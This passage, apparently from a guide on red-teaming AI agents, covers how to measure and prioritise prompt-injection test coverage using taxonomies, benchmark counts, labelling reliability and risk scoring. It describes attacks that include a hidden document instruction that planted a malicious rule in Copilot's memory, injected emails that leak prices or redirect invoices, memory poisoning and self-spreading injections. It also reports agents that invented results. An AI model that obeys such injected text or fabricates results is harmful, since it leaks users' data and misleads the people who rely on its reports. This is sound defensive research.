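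The two percentages differ because research has concentrated on a few cells. The top row alone holds 377 leaves, nearly three quarters of the total. Counting by leaves gives the most weight to the subjects researchers have written about most, and Iyer and colleagues object that this confuses research attention with a threat's importance. But counting by cells gives the single leaf for using obfuscation to disrupt a service as much weight as the 125 leaves for using it to bypass safety training.

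The coverage figure depends on the denominator. The benchmarks reach three of the four targets (75%) and five of the six techniques (83%). These figures are all correct, but any one of them alone could badly mislead a reader. A list of the untested cells is more useful because it shows that none of the benchmarks tests attacks that disrupt a service, which is true however the cells are weighted.

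The 80% figure also counts every leaf in a covered cell, whether or not a benchmark tests it. HarmBench covers four cells containing 364 leaves, but it has only 18 attack methods, so it can test only about 5% of those leaves.

A team can reasonably remove cells that its risk profile rules out. The document summariser has no tools, so an attacker cannot hijack them. An outsider who can only send email cannot alter the internal activations of a model that runs on someone else's servers. Removing these cells raises the coverage percentage, so the team should publish which cells it removed and why.

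### Nine properties that depend on context

The same sentence can be an attack in one setting and a legitimate request in another. Chang and colleagues give the example of a document that says to send the completed report to a certain address. An agent that sends the report has obeyed an injection if the user asked for a summary, but has done what the user wanted if the user asked it to carry out the document's instructions. They therefore classify the injected text together with the user's task and the system.

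The taxonomy has nine dimensions with two categories each. The right-hand column of the table lists the categories that need more elaborate attacks or extra system features, and most of these are rarer in benchmarks.

| Dimension | Simpler category | More demanding category |
|---|---|---|
| Source label | The system distrusts the source | The system trusts the source |
| Fragmentation | One piece of text | Several pieces that work together |
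| Visibility | The user can see the text | The display hides the text |
| Interpretability | A person can read it directly | A person must decode or translate it |
| Conditionality | Applies at once | Applies only if a condition holds |
| Agent state | One-off effect | Changes the agent's memory or settings |
| Topic | Unrelated to the user's task | Related to the user's task |
| Intended effect | Changes which actions the agent takes | Changes only the content of actions or replies |
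| Original task | Disrupts it | Lets the agent complete it |

Chang and colleagues include a dimension only if it affects which defences work. For example, a defence that checks the names of the tools an agent calls may stop an injection that adds a payment, but it won't stop one that changes the account number on a payment the user requested.

They also describe an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which a document about Albert Einstein contained hidden instructions meant to affect later sessions. Copilot wrote the requested summary and asked whether it had helped. When the user answered, Copilot saved a malicious rule to its memory that affected later conversations. A defence that restricts what untrusted documents can do may miss this attack, because the rule can look like trusted guidance when it is loaded from memory.

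A change to an attack can move it to a different class in one of the three taxonomies but not in another. Suppose an employee asks the office assistant only to summarize the inbox, and an outsider's email there contains a plain-English request for the assistant to send contract prices to an outside address. The table applies each taxonomy's definitions to four variations of this attack.

| Variation | PIAtlas | Matrix | Nine dimensions |
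|---|---|---|---|
| The email claims to come from the manager | Adds social engineering | No change | No change |
| The email asks the assistant to save a rule about future prices | No change | No change | Now alters the agent's state |
| The email asks for endless searches that run up a bill | No change | Moves from stealing information to disrupting service | No change, if the employee still gets the summary |
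| The attacker encodes the text | Adds obfuscation | May move to the obfuscation column | Now needs decoding |

A team that used only PIAtlas could test all six classes without noticing that it had no memory attacks. PIAtlas deliberately leaves out delivery, meaning how an attack reaches the agent. But when Damianakis and Psounis mapped 13 publicly disclosed incidents to their classes, they found that many depended mainly on delivery, such as hiding text in a web page. A team that uses PIAtlas therefore also needs the list of delivery routes from its risk profile.

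### Counting pairs of properties

Chang and colleagues used their dimensions to examine nine injection benchmarks, including AgentDojo, LLMail-Inject and several newer ones on memory attacks or attacks split across several pieces of text. Together, the benchmarks broadly cover the individual categories. Chang and colleagues then asked whether the benchmarks also combine those categories.

Nine yes-or-no dimensions allow 2⁹ = 512 complete configurations, which is a lot to test, so Chang and colleagues looked at two dimensions at a time. There are 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 pairs of dimensions, and each pair has four combinations, for a total of 36 × 4 = 144. For example, the combinations for visibility and conditionality are visible and unconditional, visible and conditional, hidden and unconditional, and hidden and conditional. The nine benchmarks include 125 of the 144 combinations and leave 19 (13.2%)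 untested.

Most of the gaps involve unusual attacks. Each of the 36 pairs has one combination in which both properties come from the more demanding column. The benchmarks miss 15 of these 36 combinations (41.7%) but only 4 of the other 108 (3.7%).

A large benchmark can still have narrow coverage. LLMail-Inject contains 208,095 distinct attacks, but Chang and colleagues labelled only its four scenarios, because those fix the attacker's goal and intended effect. Contestants varied how they wrote their attacks far more than the purpose of the attacks, so the same competition looks much broader under PIAtlas, with five of the six classes in the labelled sample.

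Pairwise coverage can be complete even when important combinations are missing. The four tests below show this for three of the dimensions.

| Test | Visibility | Conditionality | Agent state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Visible | Unconditional | One-off |
| 2 | Visible | Conditional | Changes memory |
| 3 | Hidden | Unconditional | Changes memory |
| 4 | Hidden | Conditional | One-off |

These tests include all 12 possible pairs, so their pairwise coverage is 100%, but none of them is hidden, conditional and aimed at memory at once. Such an attack is plausible. In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, an instruction in the metadata of an email attachment, where the user would not normally see it, tells the agent to save a rule that takes effect when a condition is met in a later session.

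The problem grows with the number of dimensions. Six carefully chosen attacks can include all 144 pairs while leaving 506 of the 512 configurations untested. They can't include every combination of three properties. There are 84 × 8 = 672 of these, and each attack contains 84, so six attacks can include at most 504. Chang and colleagues present pairwise coverage as a first check and use the gaps it reveals to generate new test cases.

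Their count also pools benchmarks that test different agents. If a combination was tested only on an agent that operates a graphical interface, we still don't know how well an email assistant resists it. Some labels are missing too. AgentDojo doesn't specify whether the agent's system trusts the source of an injection, so it cannot count toward any pair that includes the source label.

### Exercised and successful coverage

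These audits all examine which attacks a set of tests contains. Exercised coverage is the share of classes or techniques that a red team tried at least once. Successful coverage is the share that worked at least once.

A red team can succeed with every risk category and every attack strategy on its lists without succeeding with every combination of the two. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) describes a program that generates attacks on agents similar to OpenClaw. Its first 500 successful attacks included all 9 of its risk categories and all 12 of its attack strategies. Of the 108 possible pairs of category and strategy, the program had succeeded with more than 95 (88%) in one group of attacks and more than 65 (60%) in another.

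High successful coverage shows that the red team was skilled and varied enough to make many techniques work, and that the agent was vulnerable to them. Low successful coverage is harder to interpret, because either a strong agent or a weak red team could cause it.

The number of techniques found to work against a model depends on which attack program the red team uses. Damianakis and Psounis tested four programs against Qwen3.6-35B. AutoPI, which searches by the PIAtlas taxonomy, succeeded with more than 90% of the taxonomy's techniques, while none of the other three exceeded 65%. A company that had used only one of those three could have concluded that the model resisted at least a third of the techniques, when most of those also work. Part of AutoPI's lead is unsurprising, since it deliberately tries every entry in the taxonomy used to score it. Damianakis and Psounis partly address this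 by labelling every program's successful attacks from the text alone, ignoring which technique the program meant to use.

Reporting exercised coverage alongside successful coverage removes some of the ambiguity. Suppose two teams each find three working techniques out of 34, so both report successful coverage of 9%. The first team tried 30 techniques, and its agent resisted 27. The second tried only four, and its agent resisted one. The second agent looks much worse, but readers can't see this from successful coverage alone.

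Successful coverage also shows whether a defence has closed off a kind of attack or only made it succeed less often. Damianakis and Psounis discuss results from ASPIRE, another red-teaming system, against three defences. PI-Guard reduced the attack success rate the most but removed only 12.5% of the distinct vulnerabilities ASPIRE had found, while MELON removed 18.8%. None of the three reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

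Variety also matters for fixing vulnerabilities, because developers train models on the attacks that red teams find. In an experiment that Damianakis and Psounis cite, developers added attacks clustered around two templates to a model's training. The success rate of an unseen family of attacks then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

A program with 500 successes has had more chances to show a rare technique than one with 50, so Damianakis and Psounis also compare programs' successful coverage at equal numbers of successes. Their main count uses only the first success in each scenario, which may understate what a longer search would find.

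### Why one attempt is a weak test

A class counts the same toward exercised coverage whether it was attempted once or a thousand times. If a technique works on 2% of tries, a single try has a 98% chance of failing, and 50 independent tries have a 36% chance of all failing.

The same calculation in reverse gives the highest plausible success rate for a technique that has failed every time. At the usual 95% level, that rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n) after n independent tries. It is 95% after one try, 26% after ten and 5.8% after fifty, so one failed attempt rules out almost nothing. The true uncertainty is larger because real attempts aren't fully independent. Fifty rewordings of one idea tend to fail for the same reason.

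AgentDojo, for example, covers obfuscation thinly. Three of its 36 templates use it, and all three disguise the request by writing it as data for a tool. PIAtlas lists eight obfuscation techniques with 29 sub-techniques, and AgentDojo has no templates that use encoding or translation. A report that simply marked obfuscation as covered would hide how few techniques were tested.

Even a large number of attempts may not test a particular technique well if the attacker can use them on other techniques. Damianakis and Psounis cite Google's tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash, in which the model withstood 150 attempts by a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios. When Google restricted the attacker to one form of structural spoofing, the model held out in only 36%. The general attacker could also use that technique but had not used it to full effect.

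A team can avoid much of this problem by stating how many attempts it made and how many sub-techniques it tried for each class it reports. It can also set a minimum, such as 20 attempts spread over three sub-techniques, before it counts a technique as tested. The right minimum depends on how rare a success the team needs to detect.

### How reliably people and models label attacks

A coverage figure also depends on classifying each attack correctly. Iyer and colleagues asked two experts to label the same 115 attacks independently. The experts chose the same matrix cell for 86.1% of them and the same leaf for 70.4%. Most disagreements about leaves arose because one expert accepted a broad label where the other wanted a more specific one.

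Language models disagree somewhat more. Iyer and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro for most of their labelling, then had Claude Opus 4.6 label 200 of the attacks. The two models agreed on the target for 94.5% of the attacks, on the cell for 80.5% and on the leaf for 63.0%. When they chose different columns, they most often disagreed about whether an attack relied on persuasion or obfuscation. Both comparisons suggest that broad classes give more dependable coverage figures, though they also hide more gaps.

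Agreement is worse in some areas than others. The two experts chose different cells for 6 of 15 attacks that disclose information. That is a small sample, but this kind of attack is important for an email assistant. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) found a similar pattern when six language models sorted jailbreak prompts by the kind of harm requested. It measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was at least 0.60 for narrow categories such as password cracking but only 0.37 for malware, which overlaps with several other categories. A request for a keylogger, for instance, could reasonably go under malware or one of those categories.

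The figures for PIAtlas look better but come from a weaker check. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled the corpus, and Damianakis labelled 300 of the same records without seeing the model's labels. Their agreement scored 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques, where 1 is perfect and both missing and mistaken labels lower the score. No second person labelled the sample, so nobody knows how often two people would agree. About 99% of the benchmark templates also contain instruction manipulation, which makes that label very easy to get right and raises the class score.

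Chang and colleagues compared labels from four OpenAI models with human labels on 1,049 cases. The models matched the human labels least well on properties that depend on the user's task. In one case, the user asked an assistant to pay a bill, and the injected instruction was to send as much money as possible to another account. GPT-5.6 Luna classified the injection as changing only the details of a payment the user had requested. The human label was that it changed the agent's actions, possibly because the agent would first have to look up the balance. Either reading is defensible, so a team needs a written rule for such cases.

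Inconsistent names cause problems before a team starts labelling attacks. Iyer and colleagues found one attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), under 29 names across 376 papers. GCG searches for strings of apparently meaningless text that make a model comply. A team that built its attack library by collecting names could include GCG many times and believe its set was varied.

Broad leaves, by contrast, overstate coverage, because testing one attack would mark the whole leaf as tested. In Iyer and colleagues' taxonomy, sixty leaves each contain ten or more distinct attacks, and one leaf for altered images contains 126.

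Labelling mistakes matter most when a class has few tests. One wrong label among 50 successful attacks doesn't change the conclusion that structural spoofing works. But if only one attack succeeded and its label is wrong, the team records a vulnerability it hasn't demonstrated and may miss a real one elsewhere. A person should therefore check the label whenever a technique is counted as successful because of a single attack.

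### Attacks that combine techniques

Many attacks belong to more than one class. Of the benchmark templates that Damianakis and Psounis labelled, 38.3% use a single PIAtlas class and 77% use at most two. Obfuscation appears alone in 4 of the 252 templates that contain it, and output coercion appears alone in 3 of 391. It is therefore hard to tell from these templates how well either class works by itself.

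Taxonomies differ in how they classify attacks that combine techniques. PIAtlas gives an attack every label that fits, so one success can add several techniques to successful coverage. Suppose an email poses as the employee's manager inside a fake system notice, and the assistant obeys. Both social engineering and structural spoofing then count as successful, although the fake notice alone may have caused the assistant to obey.

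Iyer and colleagues give each attack one cell, which avoids double counting but makes some combinations hard to classify. For example, an attacker might hide a jailbreak in a web page so that an agent reading it produces harmful text. This attack has to get past both the separation between data and instructions and the model's safety training. The matrix has a cell for it, but that cell contains no leaves, and none of the six benchmarks tests it. Iyer and colleagues explain that published examples usually combine two techniques, while they looked for a single technique.

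To find out which techniques made an attack work, a team can rerun it with every combination of its techniques. The median benchmark template has three techniques, which gives 2³ = 8 versions, including one with none. At 50 runs each, explaining a single success takes 400 runs. Most teams could do this only for their most serious findings. For the rest, they can list the techniques that appeared in successful attacks without claiming that each works on its own.

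Damianakis and Psounis suggest an easier way to choose combinations for testing, which is to start with the classes that often appear together in public templates. Instruction manipulation occurs with structural spoofing in 1,633 of the benchmark templates and with social engineering in 1,360, while many other pairs are rare. But these counts reflect what the benchmark builders chose to write. The mix of techniques was quite different in LLMail-Inject, where contestants faced working defences.

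## Ranking techniques for a particular agent

A red team can use the agent's risk profile to shorten a taxonomy's list of attacks. It first removes the attacks that the system makes impossible, then scores the rest by how likely each one is, how much harm it would do and how much it would cost to test. Removing attacks is more reliable than scoring them because it relies on facts about the system that the team can check. Scoring requires estimating how often attackers will try each attack, and there is little data on that for agents.

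### Removing attacks that cannot work

The team can rule out attacks that can't work on the agent, such as memory poisoning when the agent stores nothing. By removing a class of attacks, the team is claiming that those attacks can't lead to harm, so it should write down the assumption behind each removal and the change that would make it false.

| Agent | Attacks removed | Assumption | What would bring them back |
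|---|---|---|---|
| Document summariser | Memory poisoning | The harness keeps nothing between sessions | Developers add saved preferences or a chat history |
| Email assistant | Running malicious code | No tool runs code | Someone connects a spreadsheet or scripting tool |
| Email assistant | Instructions hidden in images | The harness passes only text to the model | The company lets the assistant read scanned invoices |

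Security researchers filter attacks on ordinary computer networks in the same way. *Synthetic APTs* (2026), a study of simulated hacking groups, leaves out techniques for phones, industrial equipment, cloud services and Macs because its test network contained none of them. That was safe because the researchers knew exactly what was on the network. A company may know its own agent less well, especially if the harness comes from a supplier.

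When the team is unsure, it should keep the attack on the list. *ZERO-APT* (2026) describes an automated attacker with a library of 775 actions, each listed with the conditions it needs to work. The attacker checks these conditions before it acts, but assumes by default that the target has general capabilities. This is a sensible default for a red team too, because an unnecessary test wastes a few hours, but if the team wrongly removes an attack, it will have no test results that could reveal the mistake.

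A team might wrongly rule out an attack because it overestimates the access the attacker needs. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that poisons an agent's memory without permission to write to it. The attacker sends ordinary queries that lead the agent to store malicious records, which it later retrieves while working for someone else. The attack succeeded 76.8% of the time on average. Attacks that require access to a model's weights can also threaten a company whose commercial model keeps its weights secret. In Imprompter, another attack from the survey, researchers built prompts using models with public weights, and the prompts then worked on models whose weights they could not see.

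The team should remove only attacks that are impossible. For example, the email assistant's approval step makes theft by outside email harder, but an employee may approve a message without reading it. The team should therefore rate that attack as less likely but keep it on the list.

### Scoring five attack routes

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes a risk score with five inputs: exposure, feasibility for the attacker, impact, the maturity of the defences and observability. The simpler example below uses likelihood, severity and testing time. Likelihood is the chance that a route causes a loss in the next year, and severity is the size of that loss in dollars. Multiplying them gives the expected annual loss. Dividing this by the number of days a tester would need gives the expected loss that each day of testing would address.

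The example uses invented figures to score five routes for attacking the email assistant, all beginning with an outsider's email. The first three come from the risk profile. In the first, the assistant leaks contract prices in a calendar invitation. In the second, it leaks them in an email sent outside the company. In the third, a false note redirects invoices. In the fourth, the assistant sends copies of the hostile email to colleagues, whose assistants do the same, and mail leaks from the whole company. Shahriar and colleagues describe an experiment in which an injection spread between connected agents in this way. In the fifth, the assistant deletes meetings.

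| Route | Likelihood in a year | Loss | Expected annual loss | Tester-days | Expected loss per tester-day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices leave in an invitation | 10% | $200,000 | $20,000 | 2 | $10,000 |
| Prices leave in an outside email | 4% | $200,000 | $8,000 | 2 | $4,000 |
| False note redirects invoices | 5% | $300,000 | $15,000 | 5 | $3,000 |
| Email copies itself to colleagues | 0.2% | $5,000,000 | $10,000 | 4 | $2,500 |
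| Assistant deletes meetings | 10% | $10,000 | $1,000 | 1 | $1,000 |

Testing time changes the order. By expected loss alone, the false note would come second and the outside email fourth. The false note drops to third because it takes five days to test, since the team has to run several sessions and keep the agent's memory between them.

The order is also sensitive to errors in the likelihood estimates. Suppose the team thinks the likelihood of the false note could be anywhere from 1% to 20%. The expected loss per tester-day then ranges from $600, which puts the route last, to $12,000, which puts it first. The route stays in third place only if its likelihood is between about 4.2% and 6.7%, and nobody could estimate it that precisely without data. The team should therefore report the likelihood range alongside the rank.

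A half-day experiment may narrow the range. A tester could check whether text in an email can get the assistant to save a note at all. If a few dozen varied attempts all fail, the likelihood is probably near the bottom of the range.

A high score doesn't always mean the team should test a route next. The team already knows from the profile that the agent sends invitations without approval. If developers can add an approval step in an afternoon, they should do so before anyone spends two days proving that the route works. The tester can then check the new approval step.

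### Why multiplying ordinal scores misleads

Instead of estimating probabilities and dollar amounts, many teams score likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two scores. These scores are ordinal, meaning that they show order but not distance. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that multiplication is undefined for such numbers, which are just labels.

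The five routes show what can go wrong. Suppose the team divides likelihood into bands of under 1%, 1–3%, 3–9%, 9–30% and over 30%, and severity into bands of under $5,000, $5,000–50,000, $50,000–250,000, $250,000–1 million and over $1 million.

| Route | Likelihood score | Severity score | Product | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices leave in an invitation | 4 | 3 | 12 | $20,000 |
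| False note redirects invoices | 3 | 4 | 12 | $15,000 |
| Prices leave in an outside email | 3 | 3 | 9 | $8,000 |
| Assistant deletes meetings | 4 | 2 | 8 | $1,000 |
| Email copies itself to colleagues | 1 | 5 | 5 | $10,000 |

Deleted meetings now rank above the self-copying email, although their expected loss is a tenth as large. They also score nearly as high as the outside email, which has eight times their expected loss. Adding the scores suits scales on which each step multiplies the underlying quantity by a fixed factor, but it wouldn't fix the ranking here, because the last three routes would all score 6.

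Krisper gives an older example of the same error, from the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the highest frequency rating, and the ten-pound spill would get the higher risk rating because it does more damage each time, even though the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week.

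A risk matrix maps ratings of frequency and severity to a priority. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. The matrix can do worse than choosing at random when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Attacks on an agent may well follow this pattern, since causing a minor nuisance usually takes less effort than carrying out a company-wide theft.

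Scores with decimal places can hide the same problem. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) describes a tool that scores threats to agents using the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. It adds four weighted factors to get a base score between 0 and 1, then multiplies this by 1.20 for attacks on the model's interpretation of text, by 1.15 for attacks that chain several tools and by 1.10 for attacks that are hard to observe. The final score is out of 10, and 9 or above is critical. A threat with a base score of 0.78 would score 7.8 ("high") without a multiplier, but 9.4 ("critical") with the first one. If all three apply, every base score above about 0.66 reaches the maximum of 10, so the formula can't rank the most serious threats against each other. Users can change the weights, but they need evidence to choose better ones.

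Established scoring systems also depend on judgement. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) applies two of them to threats against language model systems, using the same assumptions throughout, but acknowledges that the process is still subjective. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates responses to software vulnerabilities, avoids false precision by using a method that turns qualitative inputs into a decision without unjustified calculation. A red team could similarly sort attacks into "test now", "test if time allows" and "do not test", with a written reason for each.

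Estimated ranges in real units seem better when the team can defend them, because they show which guesses the ranking depends on. When it can't, using CERT/CC's approach is more honest than multiplying labels.

### Rare and severe outcomes

Using dollars and probabilities doesn't solve every problem with ranking the self-copying email. Its expected loss of $10,000 a year is lower than the false note's, but a company that can absorb a $300,000 fraud may not survive a $5 million theft, and expected loss doesn't account for that difference. The estimate is also unreliable. A handful of incidents is too few to tell whether the likelihood is 0.02%, 0.2% or 2%, and the expected loss ranges from $1,000 to $100,000 across those values.

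*ISADM* (2025) is a method for modelling threats to ordinary computer systems. Its basic version scores each technique by how often attackers use it and drops everything below a cut-off, which can exclude rare but catastrophic techniques. An optional version multiplies frequency by impact to keep more of these on the list, but a technique with a low enough frequency will still fall below the cut-off. In an example based on the breach of the credit agency Equifax, simple denial-of-service attacks were dropped because they were less relevant to how those attackers had behaved, though a different attacker might use them.

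A safer approach is to keep the worst outcomes out of the ranking. The company sets a loss that it could not accept, such as $1 million, and the team gives every feasible route to such a loss a minimum amount of testing, however unlikely the route is. The team can also ask developers to block the route by design. For the self-copying email, the harness could require approval before sending the same message to more than a few colleagues. The list of unacceptable outcomes has to stay short, or testing them will take up all the available time.

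### Where likelihood estimates come from

An attack's likelihood is the chance that somebody attempts it multiplied by the chance that the attempt works. The 5% for the false note could mean a 10% chance of an attempt and a 50% chance of success. A red team can measure the chance of success by testing the agent, but testing can't show how likely an attempt is. Separating the two chances makes it easier to see which one each source of evidence helps estimate.

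| Source | Most useful for estimating | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | What attackers attempt and what harm follows | Victims may not notice or disclose an attack, and failures attract little notice |
| Threat intelligence (reports on attackers and their methods) | Who might attack, and how | Analysts see only some victims and favour new techniques |
| Bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws) | Whether an attack works on a real product | The rules and payments influence what people look for |
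| Published papers | Whether an attack can work at all | Researchers favour what is new or easy to study |
| Past success rates | How often a technique works on a similar agent | The model, the harness or the definition of success may differ |

Incidents are the best evidence that an attack is worth the effort to an attacker, but few are public. The 13 incidents that Damianakis and Psounis mapped are enough to show that a route deserves attention but too few to estimate how common each technique is. A company's own logs may be more useful, because they can include failed attempts against its staff.

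Bug bounties attract people with varied skills, and a valid report shows that an attack works on a real product. But the number of reports is a poor guide to how common an attack is. If a company pays well for reports of data theft and nothing for reports of deleted meetings, it will receive many of the first and few of the second. The company also rarely learns which attacks researchers tried without success.

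Published papers are tempting to count because there are so many. Shahriar and colleagues surveyed 274 papers on agent security, including 86 on threats. Of the threat papers, 74 described attacks through an identifiable entry point, and many used more than one.

| Entry point | Papers |
|---|---|
| Conversation (user's query or system prompt) | 42 (56.8%) |
| Tool responses | 24 |
| Observations of the environment, such as web pages | 20 |
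| Retrieved documents | 17 |
| Messages between agents | 5 |
| The agent's reflection on its own work | 0 |

Shahriar and colleagues think that research probably concentrates on conversation because of "methodological convenience". A researcher can attack a chat window without building tools, a memory or a second agent. The same bias affects test sets. Of 25 papers that mainly measured vulnerability, 14 covered tool responses, but only one covered persistent memory and none covered messages between agents. Many test sets also clear the agent's context between tasks, so they can't test memory attacks.

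Using these counts as likelihoods would be a mistake for the email assistant. A team that did so would concentrate on hostile users, but the main attackers in the assistant's profile are outsiders who can write to the mailbox and can't type into the chat window. The survey shows that researchers choose entry points for reasons other than how often real attackers use them. It doesn't measure that frequency, so it can't show which entry points are over-studied or by how much.

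Past success rates come closest to measuring the chance that an attempt works, but they depend on what the tester counted as success. Shahriar and colleagues cite WASP, a test set for web agents, in which up to 85.7% of attacks achieved an intermediate step but only 16.7% reached the attacker's final goal. A team that used the first figure in its ranking would overstate the chance of reaching that goal about fivefold.

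Success rates may also change with the harness. *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI* (Nguyen and Husain, 2025) tested the same 13 scenarios on five older models in two agent frameworks. The agents refused 52.3% of requests in AutoGen (34 of 65) and 30.8% in CrewAI (20 of 65). Refusal rates don't translate directly into success rates, because some agents invented a result instead of refusing or carrying out the attack, and one of the scenarios was a legitimate request included as a baseline. Still, the gap is large enough that a team should widen its estimated range when it uses a success rate measured in another framework.

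### What cybersecurity practice offers

Security teams were ranking attack techniques long before they had AI agents to protect. Many use ATT&CK, the non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of techniques that attackers have used against computer systems. It groups techniques by tactic, the attacker's immediate aim, such as stealing passwords. In April 2026 it listed 222 techniques and 475 sub-techniques.

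The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Top ATT&CK Techniques* project starts from the premise that defending against all of them is impractical. It offers a calculator that produces a top ten for a particular organisation. Microsoft, which helped develop the method, describes the three factors behind it:

- Prevalence is how often attackers use a technique. The project estimated it from 1.1 million recorded sightings between April 2019 and July 2021.
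- A choke point is a step where many attack sequences meet or from which many branch out.
- Actionability is how much defenders can do to detect or prevent the technique.

The method does not measure damage, which Microsoft lists as future work. A team using it to choose tests would still have to add severity from its own risk profile. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense suggests a way to do this in separate guidance on threat modelling. The team diagrams how data flows through the system and marks the components whose failure would defeat the system's purpose. It then looks for techniques that could affect those components, using the system's platform to narrow the list.

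Even a million sightings give a distorted picture of prevalence. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense warns that its data include only detected events, so an apparent rise in a technique may mean that defenders have become better at detecting it. Software generated most of the records, and nobody checked them by hand. Written threat reports have other biases. MITRE's *ATT&CK Sightings* explains that analysts report new techniques more readily than routine ones, and that some kinds of victim are more likely to report attacks. Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* compared 22 public sources and found that a third of the techniques and 85% of the sub-techniques did not appear in any of them. A technique's absence from the reports is therefore weak evidence that attackers don't use it.

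European banks use threat intelligence to design whole tests. Under the current version of TIBER-EU, the European Central Bank's framework for these tests (ECB, 2025), a bank first lists the functions whose failure would seriously damage it, usually no more than ten. For each system that supports these functions, it sets at least one "flag", a concrete objective for the red team such as reading protected data. An outside threat intelligence provider then studies the bank and its likely attackers and proposes a broad set of scenarios.

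The head of the bank's control team, the small group that runs the test in secret, selects at least three scenarios. They consider the provider's recommendation, advice from the authority's test manager, the red team's view of what is feasible, earlier tests and the bank's risk profile. The selected scenarios must include threats to the availability of a service, the integrity of data and the confidentiality of information. One of the three may be a "scenario-X", which need not follow known threats and can use techniques that nobody has yet seen. Active testing then lasts at least 12 weeks.

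Only the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act and its technical standards are legally binding, not TIBER-EU, according to an ECB (2025) guide for large banks. The act requires financial firms to run such tests at least every three years, Regulation Tomorrow (2025) reports.

Much of this would work for agents. A team can start from the company's critical functions and set a flag for each, such as a false price list in a test mailbox. It can check that its scenarios include deleted meetings and altered invoices as well as stolen data. Reserving a place for an unfamiliar attack, as scenario-X does, partly corrects for basing the list on past attacks. Choke points are also useful. The outbound channel is a choke point for data theft, so tests of the outbound tools are relevant to every technique for stealing data.

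TIBER-EU also allows "leg-ups", in which the bank gives a stuck red team some access so that it can test the next stage. For an agent, developers could insert the tool call that a successful injection would produce and see whether the harness stops it. This tests the later safeguards without first finding an injection that works.

The prevalence data behind ATT&CK's rankings are less useful for AI agents. They come from over a million sightings of attacks on ordinary systems and don't show how often attackers send injections to email assistants. An ATT&CK technique also tends to work predictably once its technical conditions hold, whereas an injection may succeed on one run and fail on the next, and its success rate can change when the developer updates the model. A three-year testing cycle would be far too slow to keep up with model updates and new attacks.

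Attacker profiles may also be less useful for predicting technique when the target is an AI agent. A bank's threat intelligence provider can describe a group's usual tools and habits, which take time to develop. But anyone can copy a published injection, so knowing who might attack an agent is more useful for predicting their goal than their wording or technique.

### The case for running a mix

Some developers advise against choosing techniques by threat. Strands Agents' *Attack strategies*, part of the documentation for a toolkit for building and testing agents, describes five ready-made jailbreak methods. It recommends running several because there is "no reliable per-risk-category mapping" from the type of threat to the method that works. Success depends on the combination of method, goal and target. For teams that are unsure, it suggests starting with one method that adapts over several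 turns and one that follows a fixed script, then adding more.

In three of the toolkit's five methods, a second language model writes the attack. It receives the attacker's goal as text and works the same way whether the goal is to leak a password or delete a file. The risk category mainly changes what the judge counts as a success, so it would be surprising if one of these methods were consistently best for data leaks and another for deletions.

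Microsoft instead organises its AI Red Teaming Agent by risk category. To test for prohibited actions, for example, the product generates prompts from the customer's policy and the list of tools available to the agent being tested. This tailors the tests closely to the deployment, but the categories have gaps. The test for leaks of sensitive data excludes leaks from memory and uses only single exchanges in English, so a customer who relied on it would miss attacks through the email assistant's memory.

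The two approaches conflict less than they seem to because they cover different decisions. Microsoft's categories determine which harmful outcomes to test, and a risk profile is a good guide to those. Strands Agents' advice is about how to persuade the model once the team has chosen an outcome, and it is probably right that a team shouldn't pick one technique in advance based on the threat type.

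The profile can still rule out some methods, because attackers differ in what they can do. All five Strands methods attack through a conversation with the agent. A dishonest employee can converse with the email assistant, but an outsider can only send emails and may never see the response. One method, Crescendo, gradually escalates its requests and, when the agent refuses, rewinds the conversation and tries again. An outsider can send another email but can't erase the agent's earlier refusal. The documentation recommends choosing by such practical differences, including the number of turns, the cost and whether the method rewinds.

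Using a mix of five methods still means choosing which attacks to test. All five come from published work on jailbreaks, so a team that ran every one might still never test a fake system notice in an email. The advice also takes more work to follow as the library grows.

The ranking therefore applies mainly to routes and outcomes. Within a route, the team should try techniques from several classes unless it has good evidence from a similar agent that one works best. For the calendar invitation, the team could try one email that appears to come from a manager, another that looks like a system notice and a third that presents the price list as part of a routine meeting.

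## Choosing a fixed subset

After ranking its attacks, a red team still has to decide which of them to run together. Many teams use a fixed subset, a list of tests that stays the same across agents and versions, so that they can compare the results. Filling the list from the top of the ranking until the budget runs out often wastes tests, because several high-ranking attacks may expose the same weaknesses.

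### Why the best attacks may not make the best set

Suppose a team has records of four attacks on earlier versions of its email assistant and has time to run three of them on the new version. In this example, each number stands for a weakness, such as a tool that sends invitations without approval.

| Attack | Weaknesses it exposes | Count |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 4 |
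| C | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 |
| D | 6, 7, 8 | 3 |

The top three by count are A, B and C, which together expose only five weaknesses. With greedy selection, the team picks the attack that exposes the most new weaknesses at each step. A, B and C tie at the start, so the team picks A. D would then expose three new weaknesses, and B and C one each, so the team picks D. B then exposes weakness 5, bringing the total to all eight.

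Variants of a single attack can also complement each other. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) shows this with PAIR, a program in which one language model keeps rewriting a jailbreak aimed at another. PAIR comes with three templates, based on role-play, logical appeal and claimed authority. The paper recommends reporting union coverage, the share of requests that at least one variant breaks, alongside the best and average success rates. A team that has already run all the variants can calculate union coverage with almost no extra work.

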